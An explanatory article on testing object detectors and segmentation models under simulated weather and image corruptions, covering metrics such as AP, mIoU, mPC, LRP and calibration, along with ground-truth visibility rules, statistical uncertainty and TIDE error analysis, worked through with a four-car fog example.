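# Testing the robustness of object detectors under simulated conditions

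## Object detection and what a simulated test is

Object detection is the computer-vision task of identifying the class and location of each object in an image. Cars use it to locate pedestrians and other vehicles, and it is also used in factory inspection, video surveillance and medical imaging. An object detector is a program that learns to do this from a large set of example images. Its accuracy can drop when a new image differs from those examples because of fog, darkness, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar street. In a simulated test, the tester uses a computer to produce such differences by altering existing images or creating new ones, then runs the detector on them and compares its output with the correct answers. Most of the published work concerns driving, where cameras are exposed to all kinds of weather and failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal.

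### What a detector outputs

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score. The box is usually an upright rectangle defined by four numbers, such as the coordinates of its top-left corner plus its width and height. The class normally comes from a fixed list such as car, bicycle and pedestrian. The confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, ranks the detections. Users pick a threshold and discard every box that scores below it, so the same detector yields far fewer boxes at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.1. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that 90% of detections with that score are correct.

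Many detectors initially produce several boxes for one object, because neighbouring positions in the image give similar predictions. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS). As *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes it, NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a fixed amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. NMS cannot distinguish a second box on one horse from a box on another horse standing close behind, so it sometimes deletes a correct detection. The paper proposes lowering the overlapping box's score instead, by an amount that grows with the overlap, so that the other horse's box stays on the list at a lower rank.

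Other designs train the model to give one box per object directly. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, a detector that predicts all the objects in an image at once. During training, a matching step pairs each correct box with exactly one prediction, which discourages duplicates and makes NMS unnecessary. Both approaches remain in use. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own paper on a recent member of the widely used YOLO family, states that most detectors that use convolutional networks (the older standard type of image-processing network) still need NMS. By default, YOLO26 outputs at most 300 detections per image without NMS, but it also has a second output branch that uses it. A tester comparing two results therefore has to know which branch and which thresholds produced the boxes, since these settings can change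 a score even when the images are the same.

### Segmentation

A box outlines an object only crudely, and some parts of a scene do not fit in one. In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) distinguish "things", which can be counted, such as people and cars, from "stuff", such as road, grass and sky. Semantic segmentation handles both by assigning a class to every pixel, but it does not separate individual objects, so two parked cars that touch in the image become one region of car pixels.

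Instance segmentation is closer to detection. For each object, the model outputs a class, a confidence score and a mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to the object. Masks of different objects may overlap, and the sky gets no mask. The panoptic task that Kirillov and colleagues proposed combines the two kinds of output. Every pixel gets one class and, if it belongs to a thing, a number that identifies the individual object.

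### How testers score the output

Scoring requires ground truth, the boxes or pixel labels that the tester treats as correct. People have usually drawn these by hand. To compare a detected box with a ground-truth box, testers compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

For example, a car's ground-truth box might be 40 pixels wide and 20 high, an area of 800 pixels. If the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so the IoU is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

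A detection matches a ground-truth object if the class is right and the IoU reaches a stated threshold, often 0.5. The box in the example passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.75. Each object can have only one match, so a second box on the same car counts as an error. A detection without a match is a false alarm, and a ground-truth object without a match is a miss. Two ratios follow from these counts:

- precision = matches / (matches + false alarms), the share of detections that are right;
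- recall = matches / (matches + misses), the share of real objects that the detector found.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes. The first, second and fourth most confident boxes match pedestrians, and the other two are false alarms. A threshold that keeps only the top two boxes gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Keeping all five raises recall to 0.75 and lowers precision to 0.6.

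Average precision, or AP, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The scoring program goes down the ranked list, records precision and recall after each box, and plots one against the other. The curve zigzags, so the program replaces the precision at each level of recall with the best precision at that level or any higher one. AP is the area under the smoothed curve. In the example, the first two pedestrians contribute 0.25 × 1 each, the third contributes 0.25 × 0.75, and the fourth, whom the detector never found, contributes nothing. The total is about 0.69, which many papers would print as 69.

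Testers then average AP over the classes, and often over several IoU thresholds. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which describes a collection of labelled street images from 50 cities, uses ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 for its instance masks. Loose boxes can count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but lower the ten-threshold average, so the two figures are not comparable even for the same detector on the same images.

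Semantic segmentation has no confidence ranking and no list of objects, so AP does not apply. Its usual score is mIoU, the mean IoU over classes. For each class, the program counts pixels over the entire test set and computes

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly gave to the class, FP the number that it wrongly gave to it and FN the number of pixels of that class that it labelled as something else. In AP, IoU only decides whether a detection counts as a match. In mIoU it is the score itself.

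Large objects dominate a pixel count. A bus in the foreground may cover more of the image than all the distant pedestrians combined, and a model can miss all of those pedestrians with little drop in its mIoU. The Cityscapes paper therefore adds a version of the metric that gives small objects more weight, multiplying each object's pixels by the average object size in its class divided by the object's own size.

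### Robustness and clean performance

NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition of robustness from an international standard, which says that a robust system performs at the same level across many different circumstances. For a detector, robustness means how much of its performance it keeps when conditions change, which is different from how well it performs on clean images (the ordinary, unaltered test set). If one detector has an AP of 60 on clean images and 30 in fog, and another has 40 and 28, the first is still slightly better in fog, but the second is more robust because it keeps 70% of its score while the first keeps half.

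The most useful measure of robustness depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a detector for a foggy harbour needs the highest score in fog, while someone testing whether a new training method protects against fog needs to know what fraction of its clean-image score the detector keeps. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) therefore ask for the clean score, the average score over all their altered images (mPC), and that average divided by the clean score (rPC). Robustness also varies by condition, so a detector that copes with blur may fail in snow.

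### Four ways of making a condition

The simplest method is to filter a photograph. The tester takes images that already have ground truth and applies a corruption such as noise, blur or artificial snow. Michaelis and colleagues apply 15 corruptions to three existing datasets, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. The tester controls only the type and strength of the corruption. The objects, their positions and the viewpoint stay as the camera recorded them, so the original boxes normally remain valid and the tester doesn't need to draw new ones. At high severity, though, a box may mark a pedestrian who is no longer visible.

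A general-purpose filter does not account for distance, so its fog can be as thick over a nearby car as over one at the end of the street. A second method uses a physical model to add weather or sensor effects. Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the Cityscapes images that Michaelis and colleagues also use, has three densities of synthetic fog, set by attenuation coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. About 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away gets through the fog at 0.02, and about 78% at 0.005. The calculation needs a distance for each pixel, and errors in those distances cause errors in the fog. Other researchers have modelled rain, snow and drops on a windscreen. With this method, the tester can set physical quantities, such as how far a driver could see, while the ground truth still comes from the original photograph.

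Testers can render a whole scene to create situations that neither of the previous methods can, such as a child between two parked cars where the photographer never saw one. They build a three-dimensional world of roads, buildings, vehicles and people, and a program calculates what a virtual camera would record, much as a video game does. CARLA is one such simulator for driving. The tester decides the street layout, the time of day, the weather, the position and movement of every road user, and where the camera is mounted. Since the program already has the location and class of each object, it can output boxes and pixel labels without a human annotator. The tester still has to choose whether failing to detect an object that is fully hidden, or three pixels tall, should count as a miss. Unlike a fixed set of photographs, rendering also allows closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions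 change the images it receives next. If the simulated car brakes, for example, the following frames show the pedestrian from further away than they would have otherwise.

The fourth method uses a learned model to generate or reconstruct the scene. Some of these models translate an existing image into another style, for example from day to night. Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears, often guided by text or a map of where the objects should go. Neural rendering fits a model to recordings of a real place and then draws that place from new viewpoints. These methods give less control than a renderer. "Heavy rain" in a text prompt has no unit, and the model may alter a parked car while it adds the rain. The ground truth comes from the recording or object map that guided the image, so it is accurate only to the extent that the model followed that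 guide. If the map places a cyclist where the model drew a bush, the detector is marked as missing a cyclist who isn't in the image. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of driving simulation research, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, that such an image remains synthetic even when the model learned its appearance from real measurements.

In practice, testers combine these methods. For example, they may use a learned model to make a rendered street look more like a photograph, then apply a filter that adds the noise of a cheap camera.

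### Why testers simulate, and the reality gap

The most obvious reason to test in simulation is that some events are rare and dangerous. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a developer would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that an automated car's fatality rate is comparable to human drivers'. The developer may need new evidence after changing the software, and road tests expose other people to the failures the tester is looking for. A simulator can stage a near-collision as often as necessary and run many copies in parallel.

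Simulated tests also need less manual labelling. For Cityscapes, finely labelling 500 images took 750 hours, or an hour and a half per image. Filtered photographs can reuse existing labels, and rendered scenes don't need to be labelled by hand.

Simulation also lets the tester change one factor at a time. Recordings from a foggy morning and a clear afternoon also differ in light, traffic and perhaps location, so a lower score on the foggy recording could come from the fog or any of these other differences. With simulated fog, the tester can keep everything else the same and attribute the drop to the fog. This works best with filters and physical models applied to one photograph. Some driving simulators give slightly different outcomes when a tester repeats a run with the same settings, which adds variation unrelated to the fog.

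The reality gap is the difference between what one observes in a simulation and what one would observe in the corresponding real situation. For a detector, the gap lies mainly in the images and the scenes. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulated view and mark differences in the overall look of the image, the vehicle model, the road markings and the depiction of road users. Neither this comparison nor a detector's robustness in simulation shows whether these differences affect the result of a test. A detector that keeps its score in simulated fog is stable under that fog, but how closely the fog resembles real fog is a question of fidelity, the accuracy with which a simulation reproduces stated properties of the real situation.

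The gap can mislead a tester in two ways. A simulation that is easier than reality produces false confidence. A detector might pass in thin, uniform simulated fog and then miss a cyclist in patchy fog on a real road. A simulation with flaws produces false alarms about the system. A detector might overlook rendered pedestrians because their skin and clothing reflect light unnaturally, and engineers would then spend months on a weakness that does not occur on the street. Both are errors in judging the whole detector, whereas the false alarms that lower a detector's precision are individual boxes that match no object.

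## How scoring differs from image classification

Robustness tests for object detectors take much of their method from image classification, a simpler task in which a model chooses one label for a whole image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, on which Michaelis and colleagues later modelled their test. ImageNet-C applies the same 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with one label each. Testers run a classifier that was not trained on these corruptions and measure its top-1 error, the share of images for which its highest-scoring label is wrong.

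Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors under corruption c by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E(s, c) is the top-1 error at severity s. The mean of the 15 results is the mean corruption error, or mCE. In a relative version, they first subtract each model's clean error from its errors under corruption, which leaves only the mistakes that the corruption adds. By that measure they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the newer ResNet classifiers, although the clean error had fallen from 43.5% to 23.9% for ResNet-50.

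### From one label to many objects

Scoring in image classification relies on the classifier giving exactly one answer per image. A detector may output three boxes for a street in clear weather and eleven for the same street with noise added. False alarms have no natural denominator for an error rate, because an image has an almost unlimited number of places where a box would be wrong. One image can also produce a match, a miss, a false alarm and a badly placed box. Altering an image is also more likely to make the ground truth wrong. If a filter stretches a photograph of a dog, the label "dog" is still correct, but the box around the dog may no longer fit.

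Michaelis and colleagues keep the grid of corruptions and severities and replace the error rate with AP:

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P_clean

P(c, s) is the AP under corruption c at severity s, with N_c = 15 corruptions and N_s = 5 severity levels. The AP values are not divided by a reference detector's score, so a point of AP gained under a mild change in brightness counts as much as one gained under heavy noise.

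A report needs both mPC and rPC beside the clean score because each can mislead alone. Since rPC is the ratio of mPC to the clean score, it can rise when the clean score falls. In one experiment on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, training a detector only on images repainted in the style of paintings raised rPC from 50.2% to 65.6%, while clean AP dropped from 36.3 to 21.5 and mPC from 18.2 to 14.1. The detector with the better ratio was worse both with and without corruption. mPC can also rise because a detector has improved overall, even if it still loses just as much when the image deteriorates.

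Averaging over severities is also a problem because the same severity level can mean very different amounts of distortion depending on the corruption and the software, as Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. For example, two toolkits both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but their levels do not correspond. When Becker and colleagues measured how far each altered image departed from its original, they found that the steps between levels were uneven and that, for some corruptions, distortion did not rise steadily with the level. An mPC therefore contains weights that nobody chose deliberately. If testers also publish the score at each level, readers can see differences that the average hides.

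### Four cars in fog

An invented example shows how much a detector's score depends on the IoU threshold. An image contains four cars. In clear air, the detector outputs five boxes. In order of confidence, the first three overlap different cars with IoUs of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78, the fourth is a false alarm, and the fifth overlaps the last car with an IoU of 0.60. In fog, it outputs four boxes. In the same order, the first two overlap different cars with IoUs of 0.80 and 0.60, the third is a false alarm, and the fourth overlaps another car with an IoU of 0.55, so the detector misses one car.

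At an IoU threshold of 0.50, all four cars count as found in clear air. The first three each contribute 0.25 × 1 to AP. The last contributes 0.25 × 0.8 because four of the five boxes up to that point are correct, so AP is 0.95. In fog, two cars each contribute 0.25 × 1 and the third contributes 0.25 × 0.75, so AP is 0.69.

At a threshold of 0.75, the loose box in clear air no longer matches, so AP is 0.75. In fog, only the first box matches, so AP is 0.25.

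| Score | Clear | Fog | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP at IoU 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 72% |
| AP at IoU 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% |
| AP averaged over ten thresholds, 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 47% |

If the tester required the detector to keep half its score, the detector would pass at the 0.50 threshold and fail by the other two measures, even though its boxes are the same. The right threshold depends on what the rest of the system does with a box. A loose box is enough for a warning light, which only has to signal that a car is present. A program that estimates distance from the height of the box needs a tight fit, because a box that is 20% too short makes the car seem 25% further away.

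### Localization Recall Precision

If the three matching boxes in the fog had fitted their cars exactly, AP at 0.50 would still have been 0.69. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, also show that detectors with quite different weaknesses can have the same AP. Their alternative, first proposed in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), is an error score that includes the quality of each matched box:

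LRP = [Σ (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ) + FP + FN] / (TP + FP + FN)

The sum runs over the matches. TP, FP and FN are the numbers of matches, false alarms and misses, and τ is the IoU threshold for a match, normally 0.5. A perfect box adds 0 to the numerator, and a box exactly at the threshold adds 1, the same as a false alarm or a miss. The result ranges from 0 for perfect detection to 1 when nothing matches.

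In clear air, the four matches in the example add 0.20, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.80, a total of 1.84. The false alarm brings the sum to 2.84, and dividing by five gives an LRP of about 0.57. In fog, the three matches add 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. With one false alarm and one miss, the sum is 4.10 and the LRP is 0.82.

LRP also splits into three parts that show what changed. The average box error (1 − IoU) rose from 0.23 to 0.35, the share of boxes that were false alarms from 0.20 to 0.25, and the share of cars missed from 0 to 0.25. An engineer would look first at the missed car and the loose boxes. LRP still depends on the IoU threshold. At τ = 0.75, the two LRP values are 0.85 and 0.97, because each box that fails the stricter test becomes a false alarm and leaves its car unmatched.

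### Confidence thresholds and calibration

AP uses the order of the confidence scores and ignores their size. Suppose the five boxes in clear air have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.50, and the four in fog have 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. Driving software that discards every box scoring below 0.5 finds all four cars in clear air and two of them in fog, so recall halves. Precision rises from 0.80 to 1 because the threshold also removes the false alarm in fog. If the scores in fog were all halved, AP would still be 0.69, but the software would discard every box.

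To choose a threshold for each class, Oksuz and colleagues compute LRP at every possible cut-off and take the lowest value, which they call optimal LRP. They found that detectors are sensitive to this choice and that different classes need different thresholds. In the example, the best choice in clear air is to keep the top three boxes, which any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 does, for an LRP of 0.51. In fog, it is best to keep the top two, for an LRP of 0.80. But a car's threshold doesn't change when fog arrives. A threshold of 0.6, set on the clear images, keeps one box in fog, for an LRP of 0.85, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps none, for an LRP of 1. A robustness test that uses the best threshold for every condition therefore overstates the performance of a system with a fixed one. The tester should set the threshold on clean images, use it in every condition, and report AP separately.

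Calibration is the agreement between confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated detector is right about 80% of the time when its scores are near 0.8. To measure this, testers sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its precision:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |precision_b − mean confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and N the total. For detectors the result depends on the IoU threshold again. The four boxes in fog have a mean confidence of about 0.53. Three of them are right at an IoU of 0.50, which would make the detector underconfident, and one is right at 0.75, which would make it overconfident.

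A detector that is well calibrated on clean images may not stay so when conditions change. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, note that a detector can remain confident even when the visual evidence has deteriorated. On badly degraded images it may return few boxes or none, and calibration error does not account for objects that have no box. They therefore add a separate monitor, which compares the detector's internal representation of an image with the average for clean images and gives a warning when the distance is too large. The monitor assesses the condition of the image as a whole and does not predict which boxes are wrong.

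### Ground truth under changed conditions

Some corruptions move the edges of objects, such as the elastic transformation in ImageNet-C, which stretches and contracts small regions of the image. If the tester keeps the original boxes, even a detector that outlines the altered object exactly will lose some IoU, and small objects lose the most. A sideways shift of two pixels reduces the IoU of a box 100 pixels wide to 98/102, or 0.96, and that of a box 10 pixels wide to 8/12, or 0.67, which fails at a threshold of 0.75. The tester can avoid this by changing the boxes along with the image. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) describes a benchmark for detectors that use laser scanners (LiDAR) in which the ground-truth box changes size and position whenever a corruption rescales the object.

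Many testers keep the original boxes even when fog or darkness hides the objects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) treats the boxes from the clear images as valid at all ten of its fog levels. It reports results separately for small, medium and large drones, which helps, although a large drone in thick fog can be harder to see than a small one in thin fog. Real recordings can also have boxes with no visible object in them. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports such boxes in KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, often because something else hides the object completely.

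Whether to count a hidden object depends on what the tester wants to know. Scoring against a fixed set of boxes measures how many road users the whole camera system fails to report in fog, which is what matters to a pedestrian, while scoring only visible objects measures how well the detector uses what is in the image. If fog completely hid the fourth car in the example, AP at 0.50 over the three visible cars would be 0.92 rather than 0.69. The clean score must then cover the same three cars. If the hidden car is the one with the loosest box in clear air, the clean score is 1.00, and the detector keeps 92% of its performance instead of 72%.

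Testers therefore need to publish a visibility rule that specifies a measure, a cut-off, and how they score a box on an excluded object. They usually ignore the object, so the detector is not penalized for missing it or for detecting it.

Under the labelling rule in *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a dataset of driving scenes rendered in CARLA, a vehicle gets a box if it is within 100 metres and at least five points from a simulated laser scanner land on it. Fog does not affect the scanner, so the boxes are the same in clear air and at three densities of fog. In the densest fog, visibility is about 50 metres, so the ground truth includes vehicles between 50 and 100 metres away that the camera cannot resolve. A detector trained on clear images had a recall of 0.62 in clear air and 0.25 in dense fog. Hidden vehicles cannot explain most of that loss, because a detector of the same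 design trained on dense fog reached a recall of 0.59 on the same foggy images, with higher precision as well. Without the second detector, readers could not have told how much of the drop came from the labelling rule.

Other researchers describe visibility in physical units. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses synthetic fog with visibility distances of 30, 50 and 75 metres, and notes that real datasets usually lack such figures. A tester could use these distances to exclude objects too far away to be seen. *Fog-FWL* (2026) describes simulated fog for laser scanners, with density set so that the signal from vehicles and pedestrians keeps on average 80%, 50% or 25% of its clear-air strength. That measure concerns the objects themselves, but a tester would need a different one for a camera, such as the remaining contrast between an object and its background.

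### Averages, worst cases and danger

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as expected accuracy when corruptions occur at their real-world frequencies, but mCE and mPC give all 15 corruption types equal weight. Frost on the lens therefore counts as much as an ordinary change in brightness. An average can also hide a near-total failure under one corruption. A detector with an AP of 33 under 14 corruptions and 3 in snow has an mPC of 31, slightly better than a detector that scores 30 under all 15, though the second would probably be a better choice for a vehicle that often drives in snow.

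*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a study of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, uses the lowest score over all corruption types at one severity as its main measure. By this measure, the two detectors score 3 and 30. The study's overall findings did not change with averages instead, which suggests that the choice matters more for judging one detector than for describing general trends. A minimum depends entirely on one corruption type, and adding a type to the list can lower it but never raise it, so two minimums are comparable only if the lists are the same. The minimum also reflects only the conditions that were tested. An adversarial attack, in which a program searches for the small change to an image that most harms a particular model's performance, usually produces much lower scores.

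None of these scores considers who is in danger. AP counts a missed car on the far side of a motorway the same as a missed car directly ahead. Oksuz and colleagues allow users to change the weights of box errors, false alarms and misses in LRP to suit an application. Weighting individual objects goes a step further:

weighted recall = (sum of the weights of the objects found) / (sum of the weights of all objects)

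Suppose a recall score weights each car by one divided by its distance, and four cars are 10, 20, 40 and 80 metres away. Missing the farthest car gives a weighted recall of 0.93, and missing the nearest gives 0.47. Ordinary recall is 0.75 in both cases. Since fog hides distant objects first, weighted recall will usually fall less in fog than ordinary recall does. The small-object weighting in the Cityscapes paper has the opposite effect, giving distant objects more weight because they look small.

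Distance is only a rough guide to danger. Missing a child 30 metres ahead in the car's path is worse than missing a parked van five metres to the side. Speed, direction and the time left before a collision also affect the risk, and a simulator can provide exact values for them. The weights are still a judgement about which mistakes are acceptable, so a tester should choose them before seeing the results and publish the unweighted score too. Weighting also cannot make up for missing labels. FogDrive labels only four-wheeled vehicles, so its results cannot show how well a detector finds pedestrians in fog, however they are weighted.

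### Statistical uncertainty

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The usual formulas for the margin of error assume independent observations, but objects in the same image are not independent. They share fog, exposure and camera position, and a box on one car can cause non-maximum suppression to delete the box on its neighbour. Consecutive video frames are even more alike.

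FogDrive shows how large the problem can be. For their tests of camera images, Panwar and colleagues used 7,188 frames per fog level from two cameras. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and provides about 200 frames per camera, so these frames come from only about 18 scenes. A standard correction estimates the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

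where n is the total number of observations, m the number in each group and ρ their correlation within a group. If every frame showed one car and ρ were 0.1, the 7,188 frames would be worth about 176 independent ones. The 95% margin around a recall of 0.60 would then be about 7 percentage points on either side instead of 1.

AP has no simple formula of this kind, because each box's contribution depends on its rank among all the others. Testers can use a bootstrap instead. They draw scenes at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have as many as the original set. They then pool the detections, compute AP, and repeat the process a thousand times or more. The spread of the results gives an interval. Each draw must keep the clean and foggy versions of a scene together, because the tester wants the uncertainty of the difference in AP between them. With only 18 scenes, the interval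 is still rough, and making 75 corrupted versions of every image doesn't help because it adds conditions but no new scenes.

Scores also vary from one training run to another. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that used a camera and a laser scanner, AP rose by about one percentage point at each fog density. They trained each version once, so part of that gain could come from this variation.

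### What changes for segmentation

A semantic segmentation model assigns one class to every pixel, so it makes a fixed number of predictions, as a classifier does. The formulas for mPC and rPC still apply, with mIoU in place of AP. If the model misses a pedestrian, it still labels those pixels, but as another class such as road, which lowers the IoU of both classes. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also reports the share of correct pixels, overall and averaged over classes, and finds that these scores correlate strongly with mIoU.

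Instance segmentation uses AP or LRP with masks instead of boxes. For panoptic segmentation, which has no confidence scores to rank, Kirillov and colleagues proposed panoptic quality:

PQ = Σ IoU / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

If the boxes in the four-car example were masks with the same IoUs, PQ would fall from 0.68 to 0.49. Oksuz and colleagues point out that PQ does not distinguish false alarms from misses. A model that detects nonexistent objects can therefore have the same PQ as one that misses real objects. The components of LRP separate the two cases.

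Fog or darkness can hide part of an object, so segmentation needs a rule for deciding whether each pixel is visible. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) sets such a rule for 4,006 real street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Annotators first labelled only the pixels they were sure about, then used the original video and a clear daytime image of the same place to fill gaps and correct mistakes. Pixels whose label changed in the second stage keep the corrected label but count as invalid, meaning that their content was unclear in the image itself. Scoring excludes pixels that were still unclear after this stage. Labelling one image took 3.3 hours on average.

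These masks allow a score that rewards a model for assigning low confidence to unreadable pixels. The model outputs a confidence for each pixel, and the scoring program treats pixels below a threshold as predicted to be invalid. It gives credit if the annotators also marked them as invalid and a penalty if they did not, then averages the result over many thresholds. Sakaridis and colleagues tested DeepLabv3+, a segmentation model from 2018. It scored 70.0 when they assigned full confidence to every pixel, but 67.8 when they used the model's class probabilities, the usual measure of confidence. It scored 73.3 when they used the annotators' mask as a perfect guide.

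Neighbouring pixels usually share a class and often an error, so a test set with millions of pixels contains far fewer independent pieces of evidence. Testers should resample whole images or drives, as they would for boxes. In ACDC, any two images selected from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. This reduces repetition, but images from one drive still share a camera and have similar weather.

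## Errors of location and errors in scenes with many objects

A detector can mislabel an object, just as a classifier can mislabel an image, but it can also miss a car, put a box on empty road, draw a loose box, draw two boxes on one car, or draw one box around two people. AP combines all of these errors into a single number, although they have different causes and need different fixes.

### How the errors arise

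Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, identified the stage at which detectors miss objects. They studied two older designs that still serve as reference points. Faster R-CNN proposes about a thousand regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. RetinaNet directly classifies a dense grid of boxes, more than 160,000 for a 640 × 480 image. On COCO, with a confidence threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

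In about 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, the detector had a box in the right place, but its classifier labelled the contents as background. Another 20% of Faster R-CNN's misses occurred because none of its proposals fitted the object. The stage that adjusts the box's edges caused at most 2.5% of the misses.

The causes of missed objects changed with the conditions, so an analysis on a standard dataset may not explain why a detector misses objects elsewhere. When people turned objects to unusual angles in front of a robot, the detectors mostly confused one class with another. In images from robots exploring underground, labeling objects as background caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. In dark photographs from the internet, the mix of causes was similar to COCO's.

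In a false alarm on background, the classifier gives a high score to something that resembles an object, such as a reflection or a person on a poster. Artefacts in a simulated image can also cause false alarms.

Miller and colleagues found that the classifier also caused most of the errors in which a box has the right class but a poor fit. The stage that adjusts the box's edges caused fewer of them. For example, the classifier may give a loose box a higher score than an accurate one, so that non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the loose box and deletes the accurate one. Blur and partial hiding make a poor fit more likely because they make the object's edges harder to locate.

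The NMS threshold affects both duplicates and lost neighbours. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes of equal height, each 20 pixels wide, and one stands 6 pixels to the side of the other. The IoU of their boxes is 14/26, or 0.54. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of the boxes, and with a threshold of 0.6 it keeps both. But the higher threshold also keeps more duplicate boxes on the same object. A detector may also draw one box around both people. If they stand side by side without overlapping, that box has an IoU of at most 0.5 with either of them, so at least one of them counts as a miss.

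Segmentation models make comparable errors with masks. If a car fills 100 × 100 pixels and its predicted outline is one pixel too far in on every side, the IoU is 0.96. The same error on a pole 4 pixels wide and 100 high reduces the IoU to 0.49. Thin structures can also disappear, because many networks compute their features on a grid several times coarser than the image. On a grid eight times coarser, the pole is half a cell wide. Blur and low resolution make both problems worse.

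An instance segmentation model may give two touching people a single mask. If the people are the same size, the mask has an IoU of 0.5 with each. At a threshold of 0.5, AP counts one match and one miss, while panoptic quality, which requires an IoU above 0.5, counts a false alarm and two misses. The mIoU of a semantic segmentation model would not change, since all their pixels still have the class "person".

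### How TIDE sorts errors and estimates their cost

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley et al., 2020) describes a tool that requires only a detector's output and the ground truth. It assigns every false alarm and every miss to one of six types, using IoU thresholds of 0.5 for a good fit and 0.1 for any relevant overlap.

| Error type | How TIDE recognises it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Change the class |
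| Localisation | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | Replace the box with the true one |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | Delete the detection |
| Duplicate | Good fit and right class, but a higher-scoring box already has the object | Delete the detection |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every object | Delete the detection |
| Missed object | No match, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it | Remove the object from the ground truth |

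To estimate how much each type of error lowers AP, TIDE corrects all errors of that type, recomputes AP and subtracts the original AP. It restores the original output before correcting the next type. It removes missed objects from the ground truth instead of adding detections for them, because the confidence that the missing boxes would have had is unknown. TIDE has no error type for merged neighbours. A box around two people counts as a match or a localisation error, depending on how well it fits one of them, and the other person counts as a missed object.

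TIDE's breakdown of errors can reveal changes that barely affect AP. One modification of Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outputs masks, lowers the confidence of masks that it predicts will fit badly. AP at 0.5 rose only from 58.1 to 58.3, but the AP lost to localisation errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points, while the losses from classification, background and missed-object errors all rose slightly.

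Some measured errors are caused by mistakes in the labels. When Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's most confident mistakes on COCO, bad annotations explained 30 of the top 100 localisation errors and 50 of the top 100 background errors. Often the annotator had left an object out. Labels generated by a renderer don't omit objects, so a detector can appear to make fewer background errors in simulation for this reason alone.

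TIDE's estimates do not add up when errors interact. In the four-car example, the foggy image has an AP of 0.69 at an IoU threshold of 0.50, with one false alarm and one missed car. If the false alarm is on background, deleting it raises AP by 0.06. Removing the missed car from the ground truth raises it by 0.23. Doing both raises it by 0.31, slightly more than the sum, because a false alarm lowers AP more when the detector finds a larger share of the objects. The gap is larger in practice. For Mask R-CNN's masks, AP was 58.1, deleting all false alarms added 15.9 and removing all misses added 17.8. These add up to 91.8, and the remaining 8.2 points appear only when both are corrected together.

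An older tool for COCO corrects one type of error after another without undoing the earlier corrections, so its figures always add up to 100. But the types it corrects last look more important than they are, and Bolya and colleagues show that swapping two of the steps drastically changes the error types' shares.

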